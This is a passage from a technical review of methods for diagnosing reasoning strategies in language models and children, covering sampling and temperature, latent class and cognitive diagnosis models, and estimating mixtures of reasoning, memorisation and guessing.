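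Eisape and colleagues drew 30 samples for each of 30 sets of words, which makes 900 answers per syllogism form. If the words made no difference, the standard error at a rate of 0.5 would be 0.017. If the words fully determined the answer, the 900 samples would be no more informative than 30, and the standard error would be back at 0.09. The actual standard error lies between these two values. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, 2026) measured how much repeated sampling reduces uncertainty on a set of programming problems. For the typical model, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the uncertainty by only 14%, because most of it came from the choice of problems. For a claim about a syllogism form, new wordings usually help more than further samples of an old one.

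*Temperature* controls how random the samples are. At temperature *T*, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a model answers "valid" with probability 0.7 and "invalid" with probability 0.3 at temperature 1, the probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5, the setting Eisape and colleagues used. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token. Because temperature changes these probabilities, an estimate of how often a model uses each of two strategies applies only at the temperature used in the test.

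In practice, a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical answers. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) asked models each yes-or-no question three times at that setting, and 83.6% of the answers were the same each time. The figure was 98.0% for a GPT model in English and 71.7% for a DeepSeek model in Chinese.

Some studies keep only the majority answer. Poddar and colleagues took up to ten samples per item, stopped early if the first five agreed, and counted ties as "invalid". This is a reasonable way to measure accuracy, but it discards much of the information needed for diagnosis. A model that answers "valid" 80% of the time would give five "valid" answers in a row about one time in three, and would then appear completely certain.

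Researchers should shuffle the answer options, because some models tend to pick options in certain positions. Shuffling spreads these picks evenly over the answers, so they look like guesses. Researchers can still detect the position bias if they record the order shown each time.

### Replies that match no option

A model may refuse, hedge or give an answer that is not on the list. Suppose 15 of 30 replies are right, 5 are wrong and 10 are unusable. Accuracy is 75% if the researcher discards the unusable replies and 50% if the researcher counts them as errors.

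Eisape and colleagues discarded such replies, while *Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) scored replies such as "impossible to answer" as wrong. With syllogisms, that rule could mark a correct "nothing follows" as wrong.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) kept these replies as a separate category. It gave nine models a set of psychological questionnaires and got no usable answer to 13% of the items, even after retries. The share ranged from 2% for one Gemini model to 38% for a DeepSeek model, so discarding these items would have affected some models far more than others. The output format also matters. When *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) asked for answers in JSON, a structured data format, none of its models refused.

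### Stability across runs, prompts and languages

Total scores tend to be stable from run to run. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran its full test five times for each model and prompt, and the standard deviation of the score never exceeded 0.6 percentage points.

Changing the prompt can alter error patterns much more than scores. Poddar and colleagues compared a prompt without examples to one with four worked examples, over 6,720 pairs of answers. Accuracy was only 3.6 percentage points lower with the examples. But in 786 pairs only the answer without examples was correct, and in 546 only the answer with examples was, so about 20% of the pairs differed in correctness. Some of those differences may be sampling noise, but two prompts with nearly the same score could still lead to different diagnoses.

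Poddar and colleagues also presented each syllogism in four versions, with ordinary or invented words and with the premises in either order. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same judgement on all four versions for 99% of the syllogisms, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 52%. Consistency does not imply good reasoning, since the small Llama 3.2 model that rejected nearly everything was consistent on 75% of the syllogisms.

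In the questionnaire study by Shao and colleagues, a model's answers differed more between Chinese and English than between repeated runs in the same language. The items were about personality and moral attitudes, so a diagnosis of logical reasoning made in English would need to be checked separately in other languages.

Some recent models are very stable under rewording. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models either a fixed number of tokens (here a made-up currency) or a 50% chance of 20. They varied the fixed amount to find the point at which each model switched to it. Across 37 rewordings, leaving out the most extreme fifth, the switching point moved by less than 0.01 tokens for GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, and by 0.86 for Claude Opus 5. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but these numbers measure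 spread, so it was the least stable.)

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the steadier models calculate the average payoff, which stays the same however the question is worded. But when the gambles were in dollars, GPT-5.6 followed that rule only at the smaller of two amounts. At an average payoff of $10 it accepted no less than the average, while at $10 million it accepted about 8% less to avoid the risk. This difference appeared only when the amounts changed, so rewording the original question would not have revealed it.

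## Sorting answer patterns into strategies with latent class models

Siegler counted a child as using a rule if nearly all of the child's 24 answers matched it. Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas objected in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* that the cut-off is arbitrary. Matching answers to a fixed list of rules also cannot show whether the list is complete, or whether every rule on it is needed to explain the data.

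Siegler also required a child to get at least three of the four distance problems right to count as using the weight first or muddle through rule, and at least three wrong to count as using weight only. A child who got two right and two wrong therefore matched neither weight only nor weight first, even if 22 of the 24 answers agreed with each rule.

Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994), in *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena*, showed how much such choices can matter. They trained 16 small neural networks on the balance scale and tested each one repeatedly as it learned. They classified a network as using weight first if it solved at least 13 of the 16 problems that this rule solves and fewer than three of the other eight. They classified it as muddling through if it solved at least 10 of the 12 simple problems and fewer than 10 of the 12 conflict problems. But a respondent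 that follows weight first perfectly solves all 12 simple problems and four conflict problems, so it meets both definitions. The researcher therefore has to decide which takes priority. When Shultz and colleagues gave priority to muddling through and added Siegler's condition, the most common sequence of diagnoses skipped weight first. Under the other three scoring schemes they tried, the most common sequence included all four rules in order.

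### The latent class model

A *latent class model* replaces the cut-off with probabilities. It assumes that each respondent belongs to one of a few unobserved groups, or classes, and that each class has its own probability of giving each answer to each item. The probability of a whole pattern of answers is then

P(pattern) = Σ_c w_c × Π_i P(answer to item i | class c),

where w_c is the share of respondents in class *c*. Within each class, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the respondent's answers to all the items. It then adds up the results, weighting each class by its share.

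Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if a respondent's answers are independent once the class is known. This assumption fails if a model switches strategy halfway through a test, or if several items share an unusual wording that confuses it.

Suppose a test has five ordinary items and five conflict items. Half the respondents belong to a class that uses a general procedure and gets each item right with probability 0.95. The other half belong to a class that uses a heuristic and gets each ordinary item right with probability 0.95 but each conflict item with probability 0.10. One respondent gets all the ordinary items and three of the conflict items right.

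The ordinary items cannot help, because both classes give them the same probability. For the conflict items, the probability of this respondent's pattern is 0.95³ × 0.05² = 0.00214 under the general procedure and 0.10³ × 0.90² = 0.00081 under the heuristic. The *posterior probability* of a class is the probability that the respondent belongs to it, given the answers. For the general procedure it is

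0.00214 / (0.00214 + 0.00081) = 0.73.

The table gives the same calculation for every possible number of correct conflict items. Its middle columns count all the ways of getting that many items right.

| Conflict items right | Probability under the general procedure | Probability under the heuristic | Posterior for the general procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.4% | 0.001% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 0.045% | 99.8% |
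| 3 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 7.3% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.003% | 32.8% | 0.01% |
| 0 | under 0.001% | 59.0% | under 0.01% |

Neither class describes this respondent well, even though the posterior for the general procedure is 73%. A respondent with a general procedure would get three or fewer conflict items right only about 2% of the time, and a respondent with the heuristic would get three or more right only about 1% of the time. The posterior doesn't reflect this poor fit because it only compares the listed classes, whose probabilities must add up to 100%.

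Adding a third class can greatly change the posterior probabilities. Suppose the three classes are equally common, and respondents in the new class get ordinary items right with probability 0.95 but guess on conflict items, with an even chance of being right. The probability of the pattern under the new class is 0.5⁵ = 0.031, far higher than under either of the others. The posterior for guessing is 91%, and the posterior for the general procedure drops from 73% to 6%.

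Researchers therefore need to check *absolute fit*, whether the model could plausibly have produced the data, as well as *relative fit*, which of several models fits better. A simple check of absolute fit is to compare the expected and observed numbers of respondents with each score on the conflict items. If a model with two equal classes predicts that one or two of 100 respondents will get exactly three of these items right, but 15 do, the model is probably missing a class.

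The model uses the whole answer pattern, so two respondents with the same total can get different diagnoses. A respondent who scored 8 out of 10, like the one in the example, but did so by getting every conflict item right and missing two ordinary ones, would have a posterior above 99.9% for the general procedure. Bouwmeester and Sijtsma (2007), in *Latent Class Modeling of Phases in the Development of Transitive Reasoning*, compared the use of total scores and answer patterns in data from 615 children. The children had to infer, for example, that stick A is longer than stick C because A is longer than B and B is longer than C. The study found that a latent class model separated groups of children better than a model that used only the number of correct answers. The model based on totals had to assume that all the tasks were equally hard for a given class, which the latent class model did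 not.

### Estimating the classes

In practice, researchers don't know the class shares or the answer probabilities. They usually estimate both by *expectation-maximisation*, which starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The expectation step calculates every respondent's posterior for every class, as above. The maximisation step re-estimates each class's share and answer probabilities, weighting each respondent by its posterior for that class.

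Take four respondents who got all the ordinary items right and 5, 3, 1 and 0 of the conflict items. Starting from the probabilities in the example, their posteriors for the general procedure are about 1, 0.73, 0 and 0. The new share of that class is the average of these, 0.43. Its new accuracy on conflict items is

(1 × 5 + 0.73 × 3) / (1.73 × 5) = 0.83,

and the same calculation for the heuristic class gives 0.16. In the next round, the posterior of the respondent with three right rises to 0.81. The process continues until the numbers stop changing.

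In the example, including a respondent who did not belong in the class also lowered its rate of right answers from 95% to 83%. A researcher who still called the class "general procedure" would be applying that label to a different pattern of answers.

Different starting guesses can lead to different solutions, because the procedure stops at any point that small changes cannot improve. Hofman and colleagues ran each of their models from 20 random starting points. Extra starting points do not help if the data contain too little information. With two right-or-wrong items and two classes, there are five unknowns (one class share and four accuracies), but the four possible patterns supply only three independent frequencies. Many sets of classes then fit equally well, so the classes are not identifiable. With three items, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies. Longer tests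 have more frequencies than unknowns, and the extra ones can be used to check the model.

Adding a class never makes the best possible fit worse, so researchers need a penalty for complexity. The usual choice is the *Bayesian information criterion*,

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where *k* is the number of estimated quantities, *n* the number of respondents and *L* the probability of the data under the fitted model. Lower is better. With 779 respondents, ln *n* is about 6.7, so an extra quantity has to lower −2 ln *L* by more than 6.7 to be worth including.

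BIC assumes that respondents are independent, which is a problem when they are closely related language models. If a sample contained ten copies of every model, the improvement in −2 ln *L* from an extra class would be ten times as large, but the penalty for each estimated parameter would increase by only ln 10, or 2.3. BIC can therefore favor too many classes when a sample is full of close relatives, and some of those classes may be families of models rather than strategies. BIC also measures only relative fit, so the latent class model with the lowest BIC can still fit badly.

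Researchers can reduce the number of unknowns by adding constraints. In the ten-item example, two unconstrained classes need 21 quantities, but only five if all items of the same type have the same accuracy within a class. A stronger constraint ties a class to a known rule. For the weight-only class, for instance, the model could assign probability 1 − *e* to the answer the rule predicts and *e*/2 to each of the other two answers, leaving only the error rate *e* to estimate. The strongest constraint fixes every probability in advance, and Hofman and colleagues point out that Siegler's matching procedure is effectively such a model.

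For language models, it is sensible to fit both constrained and unconstrained classes. Each constrained class still represents one of the listed strategies, and an unconstrained class that differs from all of them may reveal a strategy that nobody thought of.

### What the method found in children and in a neural network

In 1997 Jansen and van der Maas applied latent class models to the answers of 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8. They found classes that corresponded to rules, though some were not Siegler's rules, and no class corresponded to the torque rule. The classes between the simplest and most advanced rules were hard to identify.

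Jansen and van der Maas then studied 805 people aged 5 to 19 and concluded, in *The Development of Children's Rule Use on the Balance Scale Task* (2002), that children of different ages use different rules, some consistently and some not. *Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007) reviews both studies rule by rule. Children who used weight only tended to do so throughout the test. Some children alternated between weight first and muddling through, and some between muddling through and several other patterns. Among children aged 11 and older, one of the most common strategies was what Jansen and colleagues call compensation, which Siegler had left out.

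Compensation covers at least two procedures. One is addition. Another is to imagine moving the larger pile outwards one peg at a time, removing a weight at each step, until the two sides have equal weights or equal distances. With three weights at distance 2 on the left and one at distance 5 on the right, the left pile becomes two weights at distance 3, then one at distance 4. The weights are now equal and the right side is farther out, so the child predicts that the right side will go down. Adding weight and distance gives the same prediction, because the left side totals 5 and the right side totals 6.

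The two procedures give the same answer on every conflict problem, because each move adds one to the distance and subtracts one from the weight, leaving the sum unchanged. So no set of conflict problems could separate children who add from children who move the pile, and a latent class model will put them in the same class. Response times or the children's own explanations might tell them apart.

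The 1997 study also analyzed simulated data from a neural network. James McClelland had trained the network on balance scale problems, most of which had equal distances on the two sides, because he assumed that children have more experience with differences in weight than in distance. According to Shultz and colleagues, the network progressed through Siegler's first three rules and then shifted back and forth between the third and fourth. McClelland and Jenkins had presented it as a simulation of how children acquire rules in sudden steps.

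Jansen and van der Maas found that latent class models did not fit the network's answers, and concluded that rules could not characterize its behavior. A network can thus appear to pass through Siegler's stages even though no small set of classes accounts for its answers in detail. Jansen and van der Maas detected the misfit only because they tested absolute fit. If they had just picked the best of several latent class models, they would have ended up with classes that they could have named after rules. The poor fit does not show what the network was doing instead.

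### Whether a class is a rule

A well-fitting class is a group of respondents with similar answer probabilities, and psychologists disagree about whether it also represents a strategy or a rule. *Rules in the balance* (Boom, Kunnen and Hoijtink, 2001) lists the options in its subtitle as "classes, strategies, or rules". Jansen and colleagues accept a class as a rule only if the same pattern appears in different parts of the test, children move to it suddenly, and other evidence, such as response times, agrees with it. They judge that the "weight only" class meets these criteria and doubt that the "muddling through" class does.

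Response times also suggest that the weight-first rule doesn't fully describe the children assigned to that class. The rule ignores distance whenever the weights differ, but these children took unexpectedly long on conflict problems. They seem to have noticed the distances, although their answers didn't show it.

Bouwmeester and Sijtsma define their groups more loosely. Children in every group use the same set of strategies, but the groups differ in how likely a child is to use each one. A group that gets 60% of conflict items right might then consist of respondents who apply a general procedure to some items and a heuristic to others.

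Schapiro and McClelland question whether distinct classes exist, and they also show that the results depend on how the researcher sets up the analysis. An earlier study by Jansen and van der Maas had tested children before and after a series of distance problems, and fitted a separate set of classes to each test. The share of children in the weight first class fell from 39% to 32%, even though more children were solving the distance problems. The second set had a fourth class, for muddling through, which took in some children whom the first set would have placed under weight first. When Schapiro and McClelland applied the same set to both tests, the share rose, from 39% to 50% with the first set and from 24% to 32% with the second.

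If a researcher comparing two versions of a language model fits a separate set of classes to each, a change in the share of answer patterns classed as "uses the heuristic" may only reflect a change in what that class contains. Fitting one set of classes to both versions avoids this.

### Rules against graded weighing

The main alternative to rules is that children weigh the two cues by degrees. Hofman and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical model. For each problem, let Δw be the weight on the left minus the weight on the right, and Δd the same difference in distance. The child's overall impression is

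θ = αΔw + (1 − α)Δd,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the importance the child gives to weight. If θ is above a personal threshold *C*, the child says that the left side will go down. If it is below −*C*, the child says the right side will, and anything in between leads to the answer "level".

Some rules are special cases of this model. With a threshold of zero, α = 1 reproduces the weight-only rule and α = 0.5 reproduces the addition rule. Two problems prove that the torque rule is not a special case. With three weights at distance 2 on the left and one at distance 5 on the right, Δw is 2 and Δd is −3, so a child correctly answers "left" only if α is above 0.6. With two weights at distance 3 on the left and five at distance 1 on the right, Δw is −3 and Δd is 2, so the correct answer is still "left" but requires α below 0.4. No single α gives both answers, and a higher threshold only makes the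 conditions stricter. Someone who reliably solves both problems is therefore not using a weighted sum. This pair would be just as useful for testing a language model.

Hofman and colleagues used two kinds of evidence to compare rules with graded weighing. The first was the distribution of α across children, which should have a single peak if children differ only by degree. The second was whether problems of the same type were equally hard, as a rule implies, or became easier as the difference in torque increased. They tested this by letting the answer probabilities in each class depend on the torque difference and checking whether BIC favored the addition.

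One data set came from the 2002 paper-and-pencil test and covered 779 children after exclusions. The other came from Math Garden, an online game in which children had 20 seconds for each problem, learned at once whether they were right, and won or lost points.

| | Paper-and-pencil test | Math Garden |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the latent class analysis | 779 | 566 |
| Best number of classes | 9 | 4 |
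| Better model by BIC | Rules only | Rules with graded effects |
| BIC, rules only | 12,152 | 9,510 |
| BIC, with graded effects | 12,315 | 9,461 |
| Children who used only weight (α = 1) | 36% | 4% |

On the paper test, six of the nine classes resembled recognizable rules, including weight only, weight first, addition and torque. Children assigned to the weight only class had an average posterior probability of 0.95 of belonging to it. The average was between 0.65 and 0.77 for the other five rule-like classes and around 0.6 for the remaining three, which is too low to diagnose individual children confidently. In Math Garden, none of the four classes matched weight only, weight first or torque, and the average posterior probabilities were all between 0.58 and 0.64.

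Neither pure account explains all the results. The peak at α = 1 on the paper test is hard to explain if children differ only by degrees. But on conflict problems that addition can solve and where the side with the greater distance goes down, Hofman and colleagues found that even children who seemed to follow weight only or weight first did better when the torque difference was larger. A rule that ignores the distances on these problems cannot produce that effect.

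The difference between the two data sets may come from the time limit, the feedback or the rewards. The Math Garden children were also younger on average, and most had already played the game, so the study cannot isolate the cause. Still, the results suggest that whether a respondent uses rules or graded weighing may depend on the test conditions as well as on the respondent. A latent class analysis of a language model's immediate answers would not establish which of the two better describes its answers after written reasoning.

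### Cognitive diagnosis models

*Cognitive diagnosis models*, a related family, describe each respondent by the skills it has or lacks. Researchers have recently fitted them to thousands of language models at once. *Estimating multiple classification latent class models* (1997) sets out cognitive diagnosis models as latent class models in which each possible combination of skills is a class. A table called the Q-matrix records which skills each item requires.

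The simplest version is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". Let η be 1 if the respondent has every skill that item *j* needs, and 0 if it lacks any of them. Then

P(correct) = (1 − s_j)^η × g_j^(1 − η),

where s_j is the probability of a slip and g_j the probability of a lucky guess. If an item needs two skills, with a slip rate of 0.1 and a guessing rate of 0.2, a respondent with both skills is right 90% of the time. A respondent with one skill is right 20% of the time, exactly like a respondent with neither.

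Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, fitted DINA to the answers of 2,765 language models to 903 competition mathematics problems. They first used a program to group problems with similar texts and solutions into 28 clusters, and treated each cluster as one skill. The skills assigned to a problem could then change to fit the answer data. Because 28 skills have 2²⁸ possible combinations, or about 268 million, it is impractical to sum the probabilities over all of them. They instead estimated each language model's skills directly, together with the slip and guessing rates.

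In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) worked with 3,811 models, 9,523 questions and 100 skills. They let mastery of a skill vary from 0 to 1 and used a small neural network in place of the DINA equation. When they retrained their system from different starting points, the models' estimated levels on each skill correlated at 0.96 between runs. For a competing method without named skills, the correlation was at most 0.43, even after they aligned the results of different runs. The competing method correctly predicted 69% of answers to new questions, compared with 68% for their system.

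Arda and colleagues attribute the stability to the fixed Q-matrix, which ties each estimate to the same questions every time. High stability is therefore not evidence that the models' abilities divide into these skills. Three human annotators gave the skill labels more direct support, accepting 84% of a sample of links between skills and questions by majority vote. But even if people agree that a question calls for algebra, a language model may answer it some other way.

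Both studies scored answers only as right or wrong, so their classes are sets of skills rather than strategies. A strategy predicts which wrong answer a respondent will give, but DINA predicts only that a respondent without the necessary skills will probably be wrong. It would not distinguish between the two pupils who answered 13 and −13 to the problem 2 − 11.

A heuristic can also look like a skill in DINA's results. Suppose a syllogism test includes all 64 forms and measures two skills, recognizing that nothing follows and drawing a valid conclusion. A model that always answers "nothing follows" is right on 37 forms and wrong on the other 27, so DINA would classify it as having the first skill but not the second, even though its strategy requires neither. The heuristic could be detected from the wrong answers, because all 27 would be "nothing follows", whereas a model with only the first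 skill would often choose a wrong conclusion.

The guessing rate causes a similar confusion. Suppose half of the respondents without the required skills use a heuristic that happens to solve an item, and the other half use one that fails on it. The estimated guessing rate for that item would be 50%, although nobody guessed.

Finally, like a plain ability score, these models cannot represent the reversal on conflict-weight problems. Arda and colleagues built theirs so that greater mastery never lowers the predicted chance of a correct answer, and DINA behaves the same way as long as having the required skills gives a better chance of a correct answer than guessing. A latent class model can give the muddle through class a lower accuracy on those problems than the weight only class. If the researcher recorded which answer each respondent chose, the model can also give each class its own typical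 errors. With three answer options, this means estimating two probabilities per item and class instead of one.

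## Estimating a mixture of strategies within one model

A latent class model assigns each respondent to a single class, but a language model can follow one strategy on one attempt and another on the next. The *mixture weight* of a strategy is the share of answers that follow it. Before estimating these weights, a researcher has to find out whether the language model switches strategies between repeated answers to the same item or only between items.

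### Switching between samples or between items

Suppose models A and B each get half of their answers to ten conflict items right. Model A has an even chance of being right whenever it answers any of the ten. Model B always gets the same five items right and the other five wrong. With one answer per item, both average five right out of ten. Repeated sampling tells them apart:

| | Model A | Model B |
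|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all samples | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy on each item | 50% on all ten | 100% on five, 0% on five |
| Chance that two samples of an item differ in correctness | 50% | 0% |
| Share of items right in all of five samples | 3% | 50% |
| Share of items right in at least one of five samples | 97% | 50% |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two kinds of variation with a standard formula. If *p* is the model's probability of getting a given item right, and *m* is the average of *p* over all items, then

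*m*(1 − *m*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*.

The left side is the total variance of the right-or-wrong scores, which is 0.25 for both models. The first term on the right is the variation between samples of one item, and it accounts for all of model A's variance. The second is the variation between items, and it accounts for all of model B's. Two samples per item are enough to estimate the split over a long test, because the chance that they differ in correctness is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Judging a single item takes more samples, because five samples from model A will still be all right or all wrong about one time in 16.

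Sampling at temperature 0 can hide the difference. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.52 on five two-option items and 0.48 on five others. At temperature 1, its answers vary from sample to sample. At temperature 0, it always gives the more likely answer, so it gets the first five items right and the other five wrong every time, and looks like model B.

Real models with the same average can also differ in this way. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, put each question to models in several equivalent wordings. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had average accuracies within 0.1 percentage points of each other. But Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points more likely than Llama 3.1 8B to get a question right in all of five wordings, and 9.3 points less likely to get it right in at least one.

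Whether a model answers a question correctly usually varies more across rewordings than across repeated samples of the same wording. In a smaller experiment, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and drew five answers per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, two answers differed in correctness more often when they came from different wordings than when they came from the same one. For Qwen3 8B on one set of factual questions, this happened in 17.2% of pairs from different wordings and 6.6% of pairs from the same wording. A model that gets a problem right in every sample may therefore get it wrong when it is reworded, so a researcher should vary the wording before concluding that the model has a strategy for that problem.

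Neither pattern proves that a model mixes strategies. Model A might alternate between a general procedure and a heuristic, or it might guess between two answers. Items with more options help distinguish these cases, because a mixture of two strategies produces only the answers that those strategies predict, while guesses spread over all the options. Model B might be using one strategy throughout. On the balance scale, a model that always added weight and distance would look as if it used the torque rule but switched to another strategy on about a quarter of the conflict problems.

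### Reasoning, memorisation and guessing

Radha and Goktas (2025), in *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It*, estimated a mixture of strategies from how accuracy changes when the right option moves. They tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level test with four options per question. They placed the right option in each position in turn, shuffled the wrong ones, and asked for an answer without written reasoning. Accuracy was about 43% when the right answer was always at A and 24% when it was always at D.

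Their model assumes that each attempt at a question uses one of three strategies:

- *Reasoning* finds the right answer wherever it is.
- *Memorisation* finds the right answer if it is in one particular position, the memorised one. Otherwise it picks at random and is right a quarter of the time.
- *Guessing* is right a quarter of the time.

Let *R*, *M* and *G* be the shares of the three strategies, which add up to 1. The accuracy with the right option in the memorised position (A₁) and the accuracy with it elsewhere (A₂) are then

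A₁ = *R* + *M* + *G*/4

A₂ = *R* + *M*/4 + *G*/4.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves A₁ − A₂ = 0.75*M*. Replacing *G* with 1 − *R* − *M* in the second line gives A₂ = 0.25 + 0.75*R*. The estimates are therefore

*M* = (A₁ − A₂) / 0.75

*R* = (A₂ − 0.25) / 0.75

*G* = 1 − *R* − *M*.

In an example from the paper, a model is right 80% of the time when the answer is in the memorised position and 45% of the time otherwise. The share of memorisation is 0.35 / 0.75, or about 0.47. The share of reasoning is 0.20 / 0.75, or about 0.27, which leaves 0.27 for guessing.

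The formula for *R* is the same correction for guessing that the CogLM study used to calculate a "cognitive age", so the estimated share of reasoning is just A₂, the accuracy at the three other positions, corrected for guessing. This weakens some of the evidence for the mixture model. Radha and Goktas found that the estimated share correlated at 0.91 with accuracy across questions, and took this as support for the view that reliable performance comes from deduction. But A₂ makes up three quarters of the average accuracy over the four positions, so a high correlation was likely however the language model reached its answers.

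They also used the estimated shares to predict the accuracy on each question, and the predictions were almost perfect for questions with accuracy above 40%. This was not a real test, because they had calculated the shares from the same accuracies, so putting the shares back into the equations must return those accuracies. Mismatches can arise only where the formulas give an impossible share, such as a negative *R* when A₂ is below 0.25. The mismatches they report were on questions with low accuracy and almost no estimated reasoning.

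Radha and Goktas conclude that memorisation always contributes, because no question had a memorisation share of zero. Chance could produce the same result if the analysis takes whichever position has the highest accuracy as the memorised one. If a model had a true accuracy of 50% at each of four positions and was tested 25 times at each, its highest observed accuracy would exceed the average of the other three by about 0.14. The formula would then give a memorisation share of 0.18.

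### Why the shares are not identifiable

Radha and Goktas assume that reasoning always succeeds, and describe this as an ideal baseline. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *r*, wherever the right option is. The difference between the two accuracies is still 0.75*M*, so the share of memorisation does not change. But the second equation becomes A₂ = 0.25 + (*r* − 0.25)*R*, and in the example the share of reasoning is

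*R* = 0.2 / (*r* − 0.25).

| Chance that reasoning succeeds | Memorisation | Reasoning | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| 0.625 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |

Every row reproduces the accuracies of 0.80 and 0.45 exactly. (If *r* were below 0.625, the shares of memorisation and reasoning would add up to more than 1.) The researcher cannot identify the share of reasoning by running more trials, because two accuracies cannot determine three unknowns (*R*, *M* and *r*). Adding questions would not help if the reliability of reasoning varies between questions, because each new question would add another unknown *r*.

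In the top row, the model has a procedure that never fails but uses it on only about a quarter of its attempts. In the bottom row, the model uses a procedure on more than half of its attempts, but that procedure fails three times in eight. Only the procedure in the top row would count as general.

The share of memorisation also depends on an assumption. A model that always picks A would never be right when the answer is elsewhere, whereas the memorisation strategy is right a quarter of the time. If "always pick A" replaces memorisation in the equations, and reasoning is assumed to be perfect, the same two accuracies give shares of 0.35 for picking A, 0.38 for reasoning and 0.27 for guessing.

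The letters of the wrong answers could help decide between these versions. Always picking A adds wrong As whenever another option is right, while the memorisation strategy spreads its wrong answers evenly across the letters. Radha and Goktas recorded the letters and found that GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers were less often D than A, B or C, but their equations use only accuracy.

Their design also does not distinguish between the two kinds of switching. Four options can appear in 24 orders, and each order is a separate item. A model that always gives the same answer to a given order could have the same two accuracies as a model that picks a strategy at random on every attempt. Sampling each order several times would distinguish these two models.

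### Position effects without memorisation

Radha and Goktas use "memorisation" to mean a learned association with an answer's position, not recall of the question. A model that had memorised the text of the right answer would choose it in whatever position it appeared, and the formulas would count this as reasoning.

The formulas can also give a high estimate for memorisation when there is none. Suppose a model that has memorised nothing rules out two of the four options, cannot decide between the right answer and one wrong answer, and picks whichever comes first. It is always correct when the right answer is at A. Its accuracy is two thirds at B, one third at C and zero at D, an average of one third over those three positions. The formulas give 0.89 for memorisation, 0.11 for reasoning and 0 for guessing, even though the model can rule out half of the options.

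Evidence from many models fits this explanation. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, rotating the options so that each appeared once in every position. It measured how often a model's chosen option changed with the order, and how unevenly those changing answers were spread across the option letters.

Answers changed much more often where accuracy was low (a rank correlation of −0.95), and more often when the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. Between a question with a changing answer and one with a stable answer, the leading options were typically closer in the changing one about 85% of the time. This held even among questions that a model got wrong in every order. The unevenness had a different source, since the changing answers tended to fall on letters that the model also favored on other questions.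 Correcting for these letters made the answers more even but hardly reduced the number of changes. Ok and colleagues do not claim that uncertainty causes the changes, but a position effect can occur without a memorized answer.

Moving the correct answer among the options also does not show whether a model favors an option's letter or its position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided option D, but notes that its design could not separate these two causes.

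A model may prefer certain options whatever the item, so counting how often it keeps the same option when the order changes is not enough. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) therefore subtracts the agreement that such a preference would produce by itself. It reports a case in which answers that did not depend on the item still had a consistency of 0.87. With the correction, it finds that all seven models tested responded to the content of 125 conflict items.

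The position of the right answer is a less useful probe for recent models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put every right answer in MMLU at the same letter and compared accuracy across the four letters. When models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst letters was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 3.6 for GPT-5.2 and 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4. Prompting DeepSeek-V4 to think step by step reduced its gap to 1.5 points. If a model favors one letter throughout, a gap of 1.5 points implies an average memorisation share of at most 0.02. The method would then attribute nearly all answers to reasoning and guessing, including any the model had memorised word for word.

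### Rules and similarity in the number game

An estimate is more convincing when the data could have contradicted the model behind it. In the number game, a player sees a few numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and judges whether another number up to 100 belongs to the same concept. The player may think of a rule, such as even numbers, or go by similarity and accept numbers close to the examples.

In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) used published human answers for 255 sets of one to four examples. They gave the same sets to o1-mini, an early reasoning-trained model from OpenAI, and asked it about all 100 numbers in ten separate trials. They then fitted a Bayesian model whose hypotheses are either rules or intervals, such as 20 to 30. Its prior assigns a total probability of λ to the rules and 1 − λ to the intervals.

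A hypothesis that contains all *n* examples has the likelihood

1 / (size of the hypothesis)ⁿ,

so small hypotheses have an advantage. After the examples 2 and 8, the six powers of two from 2 to 64 have a likelihood of 1/36, and the 50 even numbers have a likelihood of 1/2,500. To predict whether a player will accept a new number, the model adds up the posterior probabilities of all hypotheses that contain it. A second fitted quantity allows for noise.

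Bazigaran and Sohn also replaced parts of the model one at a time. The table gives the average divergence between predicted and actual answers, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

| Version of the model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on rules and intervals (λ = 0.5) | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Best-fitting λ and noise | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Ignores the size of hypotheses | 0.33 | 0.65 |
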